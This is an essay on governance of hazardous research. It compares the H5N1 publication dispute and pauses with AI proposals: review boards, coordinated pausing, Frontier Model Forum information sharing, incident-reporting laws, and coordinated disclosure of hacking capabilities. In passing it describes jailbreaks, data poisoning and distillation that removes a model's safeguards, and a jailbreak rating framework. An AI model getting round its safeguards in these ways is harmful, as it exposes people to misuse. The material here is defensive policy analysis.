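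That record depends on what counts as redaction. Around the time of the 2003 agreement, Ronald Atlas, then the society's president, said that its journals had found two worrying papers in the past year and published both after the authors agreed to changes. Elsewhere, screening seems to have been rare. *One Study, Two Paths* cites a survey in which only 7.7% of responding journals had a written policy on research that could be misused. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* finds that editors faced with such papers have almost always published them in full, usually after asking for more detail about safety precautions. Similarly, ethics reviewers at NeurIPS later asked authors to add material far more often than to remove it.

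### The bird flu papers

The 2003 approach faced its hardest test in 2011, when two teams submitted papers on altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads in people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it, but it did not spread between humans. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*.

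The journals' editors asked for a review by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, the board has 25 voting members from fields including microbiology, public health, law enforcement and scientific publishing. Most of them could not have run the experiments, so the decision was reviewed by outsiders rather than put to a vote among researchers able to do the work.

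In December 2011 the board voted unanimously for redaction, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports. It wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions and leave out the methods and other details needed to repeat the work. The government endorsed this advice but called it "non-binding" in NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, also notes that the board had no legal authority over the papers.

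The journals and authors nevertheless held the papers back for months, although the authors still defended the importance of the research. US law did not prevent scientists from posting such results online themselves. This was a clearer case of moral deference than any involving GPT-2, since the board had voted on these particular papers. But the authors were not entirely free to ignore the advice. NIH had funded both studies, and a scientist who defied it might have worried about future grants.

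Redaction then proved impractical. Public health workers could have used the missing details to look for dangerous changes in wild viruses, so the government promised a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need. But a 1985 US directive recognized no category of fundamental research between open and classified. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that no agency was willing to distribute the details. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* adds that one laboratory was in the Netherlands, one of the journals was international, and no existing authority could choose the recipients.

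Meanwhile, on 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments likely to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. The pause also covered work with the viruses that already spread between ferrets, according to the announcement reproduced in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). Anthony Fauci, head of the NIH's infectious disease institute, expected most researchers in the area to sign. "There aren't a lot of people who are doing that," he said in TheBlaze's *Scientists put controversial research with deadly lab bred bird flu on hold* (2012).

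The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. By October 2012, *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) argued that safety conditions were in place in some countries and nearly so in others, and that researchers with their own governments' approval should resume. In January 2013 the original signatories and one more scientist declared the pause over. The signatories had decided when the pause began and ended, and it bound only them. The paper's reasoning also shows how an international pause can end country by country, with the first governments to give approval determining how soon everyone else resumes.

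### How the board changed its mind

In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. Kawaoka and Fouchier presented new data at the meeting and then revised their papers. The US board met again on 29 and 30 March and voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific revision.

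NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought neither paper would help anyone cause harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance, and that withholding them might damage international cooperation against flu. The minority believed Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse. They also doubted the benefits, since viruses that evolve in nature might differ and existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus in time.

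Twelve of 18 board members voted in favor of publishing Fouchier's paper. That is exactly two thirds, so a rule requiring a larger majority, or unanimity, would have reversed the board's advice.

If the majority was right in March, the whole board had overestimated the danger in December. Its members had been working from the same manuscripts, which the authors later had to clarify, so they probably made similar errors that a vote could not have cancelled out. Discussion with the authors did more to correct those errors. But the reversal doesn't clearly show that the first judgment was wrong, because by March the board had also learned that redaction, which it had thought possible in December, would not work. That left a choice between full publication and complete suppression.

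Only the Netherlands imposed a legally binding control, requiring Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper abroad. At first he planned to submit it without one, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that he risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He did apply, and the government granted the licence in late April. His employer challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds two years later. The rule did not apply to Kawaoka, whose paper appeared in *Nature* on 2 May 2012.

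Since then the United States has relied mostly on its power to withhold funding. Under a framework from 2013, the health department would fund certain experiments on H5N1 only if they met seven conditions. For example, the virus had to be one that could evolve naturally, and there had to be no safer way to answer the same question. Officials above the funding agency reviewed each proposal, and their refusal was final. This moved the decision to before the experiment, when a scientist has no results to publish.

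In October 2014 the White House paused funding for a broader group of experiments on flu, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause applied to every federal agency, so a researcher turned down by one could not go to another. Epstein points out that these rules, including the latest version from 2024, apply only to government-funded research. Covering private research would take new regulations or a new law.

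### The Stanford review board

The bird flu case had lacked a trusted body to decide who should see sensitive work. In May 2022 Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University suggested one for AI in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*. They observed that developers of foundation models followed very different release policies. Meta and EleutherAI, a research collective, favoured open release, OpenAI offered access through a hosted service, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. Liang and colleagues saw a problem in each developer setting its policy independently, partly because a single developer could cause great harm by releasing something unsafe.

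They proposed a foundation models review board with members from universities, companies and civil society. It would handle researchers' access to models, but not products, through a five-step process.

1. A developer announces which models are available and which research questions it considers most important.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, explaining the project, the kind of access it needs and how the team would handle ethical and security risks.
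3. At least three board members review the proposal, one of them from the developer. They can question the researcher and negotiate a different form of access.
4. The board's chairs summarise the reviews and recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer the request.
5. The developer makes the final decision and, if it approves, gives the researcher access.

A developer could reject the board's advice, but others would see that it had. Liang and colleagues expected discussion to sometimes bring out new information and change a developer's mind. Norms would then develop from many specific decisions, as case law does. Researchers would also have to mention any similar proposal they had sent to another developer, so that reviewers could coordinate. This would have given rival companies a regular way to learn how others were handling the same request.

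Participation would have been voluntary at every stage. A developer could decline to join, offer only some of its models, or overrule the board. More importantly, the board would have reviewed requests for access, so a developer that wanted to publish open weights would have had nothing to submit. Meta had released its OPT models that month, and the smaller ones were available to anyone. The proposal would have done more to persuade secretive developers to share with careful researchers than to restrain the developer most eager to publish.

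The board could still have improved decisions. Companies might have learned from individual requests which forms of access were safe, and a published refusal to follow the board's advice could have embarrassed them. The people behind earlier norms knew of the idea. Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Irene Solaiman, who had worked on GPT-2's staged release, appear in the acknowledgements, as does Shevlane.

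There is no sign that anyone set up the board. In 2023 the same Stanford centre held a workshop with Princeton on the responsible release of open models, but Klyman's *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* does not mention the board. The centre later created an advisory board, but its job is to guide an index that scores how much developers disclose, according to Stanford HAI's *CRFM Names Advisory Board*.

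### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed something closer to the 1974 moratorium in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Under their proposal, developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as substantial skill at helping someone build a weapon. If a model has one, its developer pauses some of its research and development. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work too. They then study the capability and put safeguards in place, and resume only when agreed safety thresholds have been met.

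Under the scheme, a company would have to pause because a competitor's model had failed a test, even if it thought its own model was safe. Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ in how strictly they require a company to pause.

| Version | When a company pauses | What holds it to the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | When it chooses to, after a failed test | Public pressure |
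| Pausing agreement | When the conditions it has agreed with other developers are met | Its agreement with them |
| Shared auditor | When one auditor, testing all the participants' models, finds that any has failed | Its agreement, and the auditor's findings |
| Legal requirement | When tests required by law find a dangerous capability | The law |

In the voluntary version, companies learn of rivals' test results, which may be valuable, but each keeps the right to decide alone, so the company least worried by a result can carry on. Under both the agreement and the shared auditor, companies give up part of that right in advance. With the agreement alone, a developer still tests its own model and has a strong reason to conclude that it passed. The shared auditor solves this problem. Only the legal version binds companies that refuse to join, and only where the law applies.

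Letting any failed test pause every developer makes it more likely that someone will catch a shared danger. Suppose five companies have similar models with the same dangerous capability, and each company's test has a 60% chance of detecting it. If the tests fail independently, the chance that at least one detects the capability is about 99%. But false alarms also become more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a harmless model, five tests would trigger an unnecessary pause about 23% of the time. Developers might reasonably accept some false alarms, because a temporary pause is easier to reverse than the release of open weights. Both percentages would be lower if the companies used a single auditor or similar tests, because the errors would overlap.

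Notification has its own risks. Other developers would learn that a dangerous skill is achievable, and a useful explanation may reveal how the model gained it. The news could also leak to people outside the scheme. Developers would have to describe the danger well enough for others to recognise related work without explaining how to reproduce it, a problem that the US biosecurity board never fully solved.

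A pause also hurts the leading companies most and gives outsiders time to catch up. Alaga and Schuett were themselves concerned that an agreement might break competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists an agreed pause as one way AI companies could cooperate directly, but regards limits on output as one of the legal risks.

### Pledges and proposals since 2023

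No group of AI developers has adopted coordinated pausing. The closest commitments are individual. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers each promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that the company itself would set. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that companies revise such commitments unilaterally and have no forum where they must justify their safety decisions. It also cites the evaluation group METR, which found that the companies' policies share no common threshold for calling a capability dangerous. Without a common threshold, developers could not agree on when a pause should begin.

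In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's control, that competition discouraged any company from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing these tools before the government got involved.

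That September, the leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories also endorsed a slower pace of development, all within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of the laboratories could in theory have slowed down at any time. The leaders' proposals depended on rivals doing the same and, to some extent, on regulation, which the White House was reluctant to impose.

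Later that month six US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe its commitments as voluntary. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which examined forty laws, codes and agreements for any power to halt an AI system, lists a voluntary commitment by six companies that is apparently the same document. That document recommends internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee, but has no provision for stopping anything. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this would stop one product without pausing similar work elsewhere.

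Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he also suggests that the government should be able to block training or releases. Unlike coordinated pausing, the wait would apply to every new model, whether or not a test had found a danger. This avoids disputes over what counts as failing a test, but a fixed period could be too short for a serious problem and needlessly long for a harmless model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

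### How far the biological precedent carries over

The flu researchers were a small group who mostly knew who else could do the work, and 39 signatures covered much of the group. Machine learning has far too many researchers for that. The companies developing the most capable models are a closer match because they are few and well known. Biology therefore offers more support for a pause among those companies than for a publication rule covering thousands of researchers.

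Even those companies differ from the biologists in how they are funded. NIH paid for both bird flu studies, and after 2013 the US government could make its rules binding by refusing to fund work that broke them. AI companies raise their own money, much of it from investors who expect rapid progress. They resemble the privately funded laboratories that the US rules on pathogens still do not cover. The techniques discussed at Asilomar also had no market yet, whereas a pause in AI would interrupt a business in which the leading companies compete fiercely.

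The US government was also already inspecting the flu laboratories periodically and reviewing their security, because H5N1 is on its list of controlled organisms. The pause needed no new inspection body, partly because so few places could do the work. By contrast, an AI company can train a model on computers it also uses for ordinary business, so its competitors would have little way of telling whether it had stopped training.

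Another difference is that the 1974 and 2012 pauses stopped experiments, while most AI norms have concerned what to publish once the work is finished. Asilomar could let research resume because good containment reduced the danger of an accident. An AI company can similarly contain a model by guarding it and restricting what it is allowed to do, but not after publishing the weights. Coordinated pausing is therefore much closer to Asilomar than a release board is, because it applies during development.

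AI developers can control access to their work more easily than the biologists could. The US board wanted to give the flu details only to those who needed them, but a reader who has learned a method can't be made to forget it. A company that hosts its model can let researchers and customers use it without giving them the weights, and can monitor for misuse and withdraw access later. This gives AI developers a workable alternative to publishing a model or suppressing it, as long as every developer with a comparable model also keeps its weights private.

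## Information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

In 2019 OpenAI did not know whom to approach at other laboratories about their unreleased models. Six frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have a regular channel for some of these discussions through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it. According to the Forum's *Publications* page, it launched on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

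The Forum launched with a mandate to set up trusted, secure ways for companies, governments and others to exchange information about AI safety and risks. It also publishes guidance on testing and security. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), its executive director told a US House subcommittee that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations. US tax law classes the Forum with trade associations. It exists to serve its members, and nothing it has published gives it power over their products.

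### The agreement of March 2025

The Forum's members took 20 months to sign a formal information-sharing agreement. For about a year of that time, the Forum worked with their experts and lawyers on what the companies could share and what legal protection they would need. Meanwhile, it tried smaller exchanges. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. It did the same with OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

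The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that members can exchange.

- **Flaws** are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety or security. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the material a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share who may be responsible, what methods they use and what technical traces they leave.
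- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, hacking, or acting autonomously.

Flaws and threats are routine concerns in computer security, where companies have long warned one another about attackers. The third category matters most for release decisions. If a developer finds that its model can help with a dangerous step in making a pathogen, other models of similar strength may be able to as well, including those that its competitors are about to launch.

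Companies signed the agreement voluntarily. The Forum says it enables them to share information, but does not state a duty to pass on any particular finding. The exchanges are confidential. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 states that its legal and technical arrangements protected intellectual property and kept members within competition law.

The full agreement is not public, so outsiders have to rely on the Forum's own summaries. The agreement could contain a stronger term that the summaries omit, such as a promise to consult rivals before a risky launch. That seems unlikely, because such a promise would be good publicity, but companies worried about competition law might prefer to keep it quiet.

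### What members may do with the information

As with coordinated pausing, a warning about a dangerous capability could help rivals to reproduce it. The Forum therefore restricts how recipients use what they learn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a short policy paper published in May, sets out nine permitted uses. Members may use the information to

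- detect threats
- make the development of models safer
- prepare for incidents
- design safety and security tests
- strengthen safeguards
- do safety research
- write internal safety policies
- monitor for misuse
- find weaknesses in their own systems.

These limits should make companies more willing to share information, but they are hard to enforce, and the Forum has not published how it would detect or respond to a breach. Members probably find it easier to share a list of jailbreaks than to explain how a dangerous capability emerged.

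Two of the permitted uses could affect a release. A company might learn of a danger from a competitor, add a test for it, find the same problem in its own unreleased model and postpone the launch. It might also tighten its internal rules on what it publishes. This would be at least a limited form of collective deliberation, and it could happen early enough to affect what is released.

The Forum's published terms do not require a member to tell the others before it releases a model. They also do not call for the six companies to judge a release jointly, or allow one member to delay another's release. The Forum describes the sharing as ongoing, without tying it to any launch date. A company could therefore follow every published term and still report a dangerous capability only after releasing the model.

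How much this matters depends on how much the companies still disagree after talking. In the worked example of the unilateralist's curse, the harmful release would happen 65% of the time if six developers acted separately, but less than 1% of the time if they pooled all their estimates.

Under the Forum's agreement, members share much less than that. They exchange evidence of particular dangers, but each keeps its own overall view of whether a release is worthwhile, and its commercial interest in the answer. This evidence is still the kind most likely to help, because nearly all of it is bad news, and the developer most eager to release is likely to be the one that has missed some. However, an optimistic developer can accept a rival's finding and still conclude that its own safeguards will be sufficient.

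The calculation also assumes that nobody else can make the release. If three more developers outside the group each decide alone, the chance of the harmful release rises from under 1% to 41%, even though the six members share everything. The Forum's six members are all American. Non-members include Mistral AI in France, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, and the American developer of the Grok models. The Forum said in February 2026 that it planned to try voluntary sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies. In May it still described this expansion as future work.

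In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which sets out a common scale for scoring jailbreaks that unlock hacking skills. Assessors consider how much capability an attacker gains, how wide a range of tasks the jailbreak covers, how easy it is to use, and how easily someone could discover it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compared the framework to the scoring system that security staff already use for software flaws.

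A shared scale should help companies understand one another's warnings if different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores. The Forum plans to test whether they do and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. But the announcement doesn't specify a score at which a company must fix a model or take it offline, so two members could agree that a jailbreak is severe and still respond differently.

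### What members have shared so far

The evidence that companies use the agreement comes mostly from the Forum. In its February 2026 update, the Forum reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also said its staff had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and computer security prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes.

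By May the Forum was calling the first year's results promising and crediting the exchanges with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not describe the improvements, give the number of exchanges or mention any release that a member had changed. Confidentiality may explain some of this, since a detailed account of a jailbreak could help attackers. But without more detail, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies share their most worrying findings or only those they lose little by sharing.

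Meserole confirmed in his June testimony that all six members had joined the agreement. He asked Congress to build on existing channels instead of creating new ones, and to clarify what companies may share under competition and export-control law. He also wanted clearer rules on when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to government agencies. The legal limits were evidently still uncertain after more than a year of sharing.

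Meserole also argued that the hacking skills of the newest models should not have surprised anyone. Early in 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. Leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos model later scored 93%. He said that if policymakers were surprised, they should take that as a warning.

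This was a fair point about public forecasts, but it also reveals a weakness in the Forum's arrangement. The Forum's mandate included sharing information with governments from the beginning, but only members could use its channel for reporting capabilities of concern. Many developers have separate voluntary arrangements with the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Companies can use these to inform officials, but briefing their own government does not by itself warn their competitors.

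### Cooperation against copying

The best-documented case of sharing outside the Forum's own publications is about protecting models from adversarial distillation, in which someone sends a huge number of questions to a powerful model, against the owner's terms of service, and trains another model on the answers. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Forum each published warnings about the practice in February 2026. In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts by Chinese competitors. The report relied on people familiar with the matter and called the collaboration rare.

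There is a safety argument for preventing distillation. As Meserole explained to Congress, distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then publishes the new model openly, criminals can use it with no risk of being cut off. Copying also worsens the unilateralist's curse by increasing the number of developers who can release a given capability. Preventing it would therefore help even if no developer's judgment improved.

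But the companies also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since a competitor that copies their models can offer similar abilities without paying for the original research. Because sharing served both safety and profit, the case is weak evidence of how the companies would behave if the two conflicted.

It does suggest some conditions under which rivals cooperate. All three companies were losing to the same outsiders. A warning was useful to each of them, because a copier that one company blocks can move on to another. Sharing the information presumably did them little harm, since a description of suspicious accounts reveals little about how a company builds its models, and it didn't require any of them to delay a product.

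A joint decision about release would have none of these advantages. The company closest to launching a model would have to reveal its plans to competitors. If they persuaded it to wait, it would lose sales while they caught up, and whoever released next might gain from the delay. So although the copying case is good evidence that AI companies can organise a common defence, it is only weak evidence that they could agree to hold back a model.

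A more hopeful view is that cooperation usually starts with the easy cases. The Forum's staff stress that sharing depends on trust, and the companies now have contacts, secure systems and legal arrangements that they lacked in 2019. A harder agreement would need all of these. In September 2026 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the same three companies were planning a separate standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027.

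Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are still planning a new standards body, which would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies are modelling it on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine and expel its members. If the new authority had similar powers and used them to enforce rules on release, its members would give up far more independence than the Forum requires.

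The effort to prevent copying may also make a broader agreement harder to reach. DeepSeek has been accused of distilling American models, and it is one of the developers whose participation would matter most in any agreement on open weights. Companies that exchange intelligence about a competitor are in a weak position to ask it to share its own dangerous findings.

### Channels that involve governments

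Other information-sharing arrangements include governments. They differ in who must inform whom, and in whether the warning comes before or after something goes wrong.

| Channel | Who tells whom | When | Developers outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | Members tell one another | Whenever a member chooses | All but the six members |
| California law | A developer tells state authorities | After a defined incident | Those below the law's computing threshold |
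| EU AI Act | A developer tells the EU's AI Office | After a serious incident | Those whose models the Act does not class as a systemic risk, and those that stay out of the EU market |
| Paris Call | Companies and governments alert one another | After serious incidents or early signs of them, by a procedure still to be settled | Amazon, Google, Meta and all Chinese developers |
| US–China channel | One government tells the other | After a serious incident, once the channel exists | Developers based in other countries |

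#### Reporting duties in California and the EU

The two laws are the only channels in the table that create a legal duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

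Both laws identify the most powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10^25 arithmetic operations in the EU and 10^26 in California. A model below either threshold can still be dangerous, particularly if its developer saved computation by training it on a stronger model's answers.

Neither law requires a developer to warn its competitors, and publishing a model does not count as an incident. If a company released a model's weights openly and others considered the release reckless, the company would have nothing to report under these provisions until an incident occurred. An authority that received a report could use it to warn other developers, but the model would already have been released.

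The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping mandatory reporting separate from voluntary sharing. If telling other members about a problem automatically created a duty to report it to a regulator, companies would share less. Very broad definitions of what must be reported could also overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and short deadlines could force companies to explain a failure before they understand it. The Forum would leave near misses and early warning signs mainly to voluntary channels.

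The Forum's members benefit from narrow legal duties, so it is hardly neutral, but its concern about discouraging candour is plausible. However, near misses are the most useful information for anyone about to make a similar release. If companies discuss them only within a private group of six, regulators and all other developers have to wait for an accident to learn about the risk. A regulator could reduce this problem by accepting confidential reports of near misses without penalising the companies that send them.

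#### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron, several governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Its third commitment concerns information sharing, reporting and early warning. Signatories see value in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures to control an AI system, and signs that serious harm may be coming, whether between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments.

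In principle this goes further than the reporting laws, since it includes warnings between developers before any harm has occurred. The wording on how this would work is much weaker. Signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and have not decided what it would cover. Developers also promise to have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training, but each company decides when to use them. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak, and noted that it sets no shared limits on risk.

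The list of signatories was still changing in the first two days. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies, with the statement still open to others. The Dutch government's version, published the next day, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Of the Forum's six members, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are on both lists, while Amazon, Google and Meta are on neither. The United States and China did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

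The Paris Call includes some developers that the Forum leaves out, among them Mistral AI, Cohere and Black Forest Labs. Hugging Face, whose website hosts a large share of the world's open models, also signed. The Paris Call is therefore a more natural place than the Forum to discuss open weights. The declaration acknowledges the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, but it also aims to preserve the benefits of open development. It has no provision for consulting other signatories before publishing weights.

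#### The US–China channel

Only one of the five arrangements connects the United States with China, and it is between their governments. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, each government announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House used the term "SI incidents", with "SI" standing for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text has "AI incidents". The two sides seem to mean the same thing, but they will need a common definition of an incident to know when to use the channel.

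*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Seven weeks later, the U.S. and Chinese governments were still developing their AI incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reported that on 10 November Bessent described it as a planned way to give rapid warnings about serious incidents. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that the channel would cover each country's own models and that the governments also intend to compare methods for testing advanced models.

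Comparing test methods may eventually improve release decisions more than the alerts will. If American and Chinese developers tested for the same dangers, they would be less likely to reach different conclusions about similar models. An alert would have to pass through both governments. A company would tell its own government, which would decide whether to inform the other, and the second government would then have to contact its own developers. Each government might hesitate to reveal a weakness in its country's best models to its main rival. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI could hear of an American accident this way, but neither they nor the American companies would have reason to expect to hear about the other side's doubts before a release.

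## Restricted release and coordinated disclosure of hacking capabilities

People who find flaws in software had to decide what to publish long before AI developers did. Knowing about a flaw in a widely used program helps both the people who maintain it and criminals who want to break in, and several people may find the flaw independently. The usual practice, called coordinated disclosure, is to tell those who can fix or defend against a danger before telling the public. This brings in the people an attacker would target, unlike the Frontier Model Forum's private channel, which connects developers with one another.

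In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws in large numbers. The company gave it to selected defenders first, applying coordinated disclosure to a whole capability instead of a single flaw.

### Private report, repair and publication

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the maintainers. They check that it is real, write a fix, and agree with the finder on a date to release it. Everyone involved keeps the flaw secret until then, under what is called an embargo. On the agreed date, the maintainers release the fix with an advisory, a notice that explains the problem and who needs to act. The fix itself reveals the flaw, because attackers can compare the new code with the old.

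A disclosure in July 2026 seems to have gone to plan. Adam Kues, a security researcher, found a way for outsiders to take over websites built with WordPress. According to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), Kues reported the problem, and on 17 July WordPress released repaired versions and forced affected sites to update automatically. Protection was still uneven because Wordfence, which sells a firewall for WordPress sites, shielded its paying customers the same day but scheduled the same protection for its free users a month later.

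An embargo is less demanding than most publication norms in machine learning. It usually lasts weeks or months and ends on a known date, and the finder still gets the credit. To stop maintainers from ignoring a report, finders commonly set a deadline, often 90 days, and publish when it passes whether or not a repair exists. The deadline helps pressure slow companies, but it also means that the finder never fully gives up the right to publish unilaterally. An embargo also doesn't restrain anyone who discovers the flaw separately.

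### Proposals to extend the practice to AI

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) designed a process with three roles for disclosing dangerous abilities found in AI models, such as skill at hacking or designing weapons. They interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society.

- Finders discover the ability. They may be the developer's own testers, outside evaluators, government staff or independent researchers.
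- A coordinator, preferably a government office, sorts the reports and passes on the serious ones.
- Defenders act on the reports. They include government agencies, other AI companies, and businesses exposed to a particular threat, such as firms that make DNA to order.

The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of the hacking capability. They would need more time than software maintainers do. A maintainer can usually remove a flaw with an update, but a company that guards its own model cannot stop others from eventually building a similar one, so defenders have to strengthen everything that such a model could attack.

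One of the paper's hypothetical cases closely resembles what happened two years later. Partway through training, a developer discovers that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA confirms the result and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Government agencies then work with the developer to find weaknesses in infrastructure so operators can fix them. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model and achieves little with it.

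That ending depends on nobody hostile having a comparable model for a year and on the developer being willing to report. O'Brien and colleagues found several reasons a company might stay silent. It might fear that officials would leak its trade secrets or that the news would damage its reputation. Testing can also be legally risky, because someone who gets a model to reveal nuclear secrets may be breaking the law.

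*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) deals with flaws in AI systems themselves, such as jailbreaks. It proposes a standard report form and disclosure programmes that protect outside researchers from legal action. It also calls for shared infrastructure for sending a report to everyone it affects, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. In ordinary software security, a finder can usually tell which maintainer to contact, but a finder who reports a jailbreak to only one AI company may leave several others exposed.

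Under either proposal, developers would learn more about dangers before acting, which would help collective deliberation. But each developer would still decide for itself whether and when to release a model.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, declined to release it generally. It offered the model to defenders through a programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model usage credits, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

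Anthropic granted access itself, and its description of the programme mentions no outside body that approved the list of partners or the decision to restrict the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also members of the Frontier Model Forum, were launch partners, so some of Anthropic's competitors could try the model. OpenAI and Meta were not on the launch list. A partner could presumably give advice or decline to take part, but none had a vote on whether or when Anthropic should release the model.

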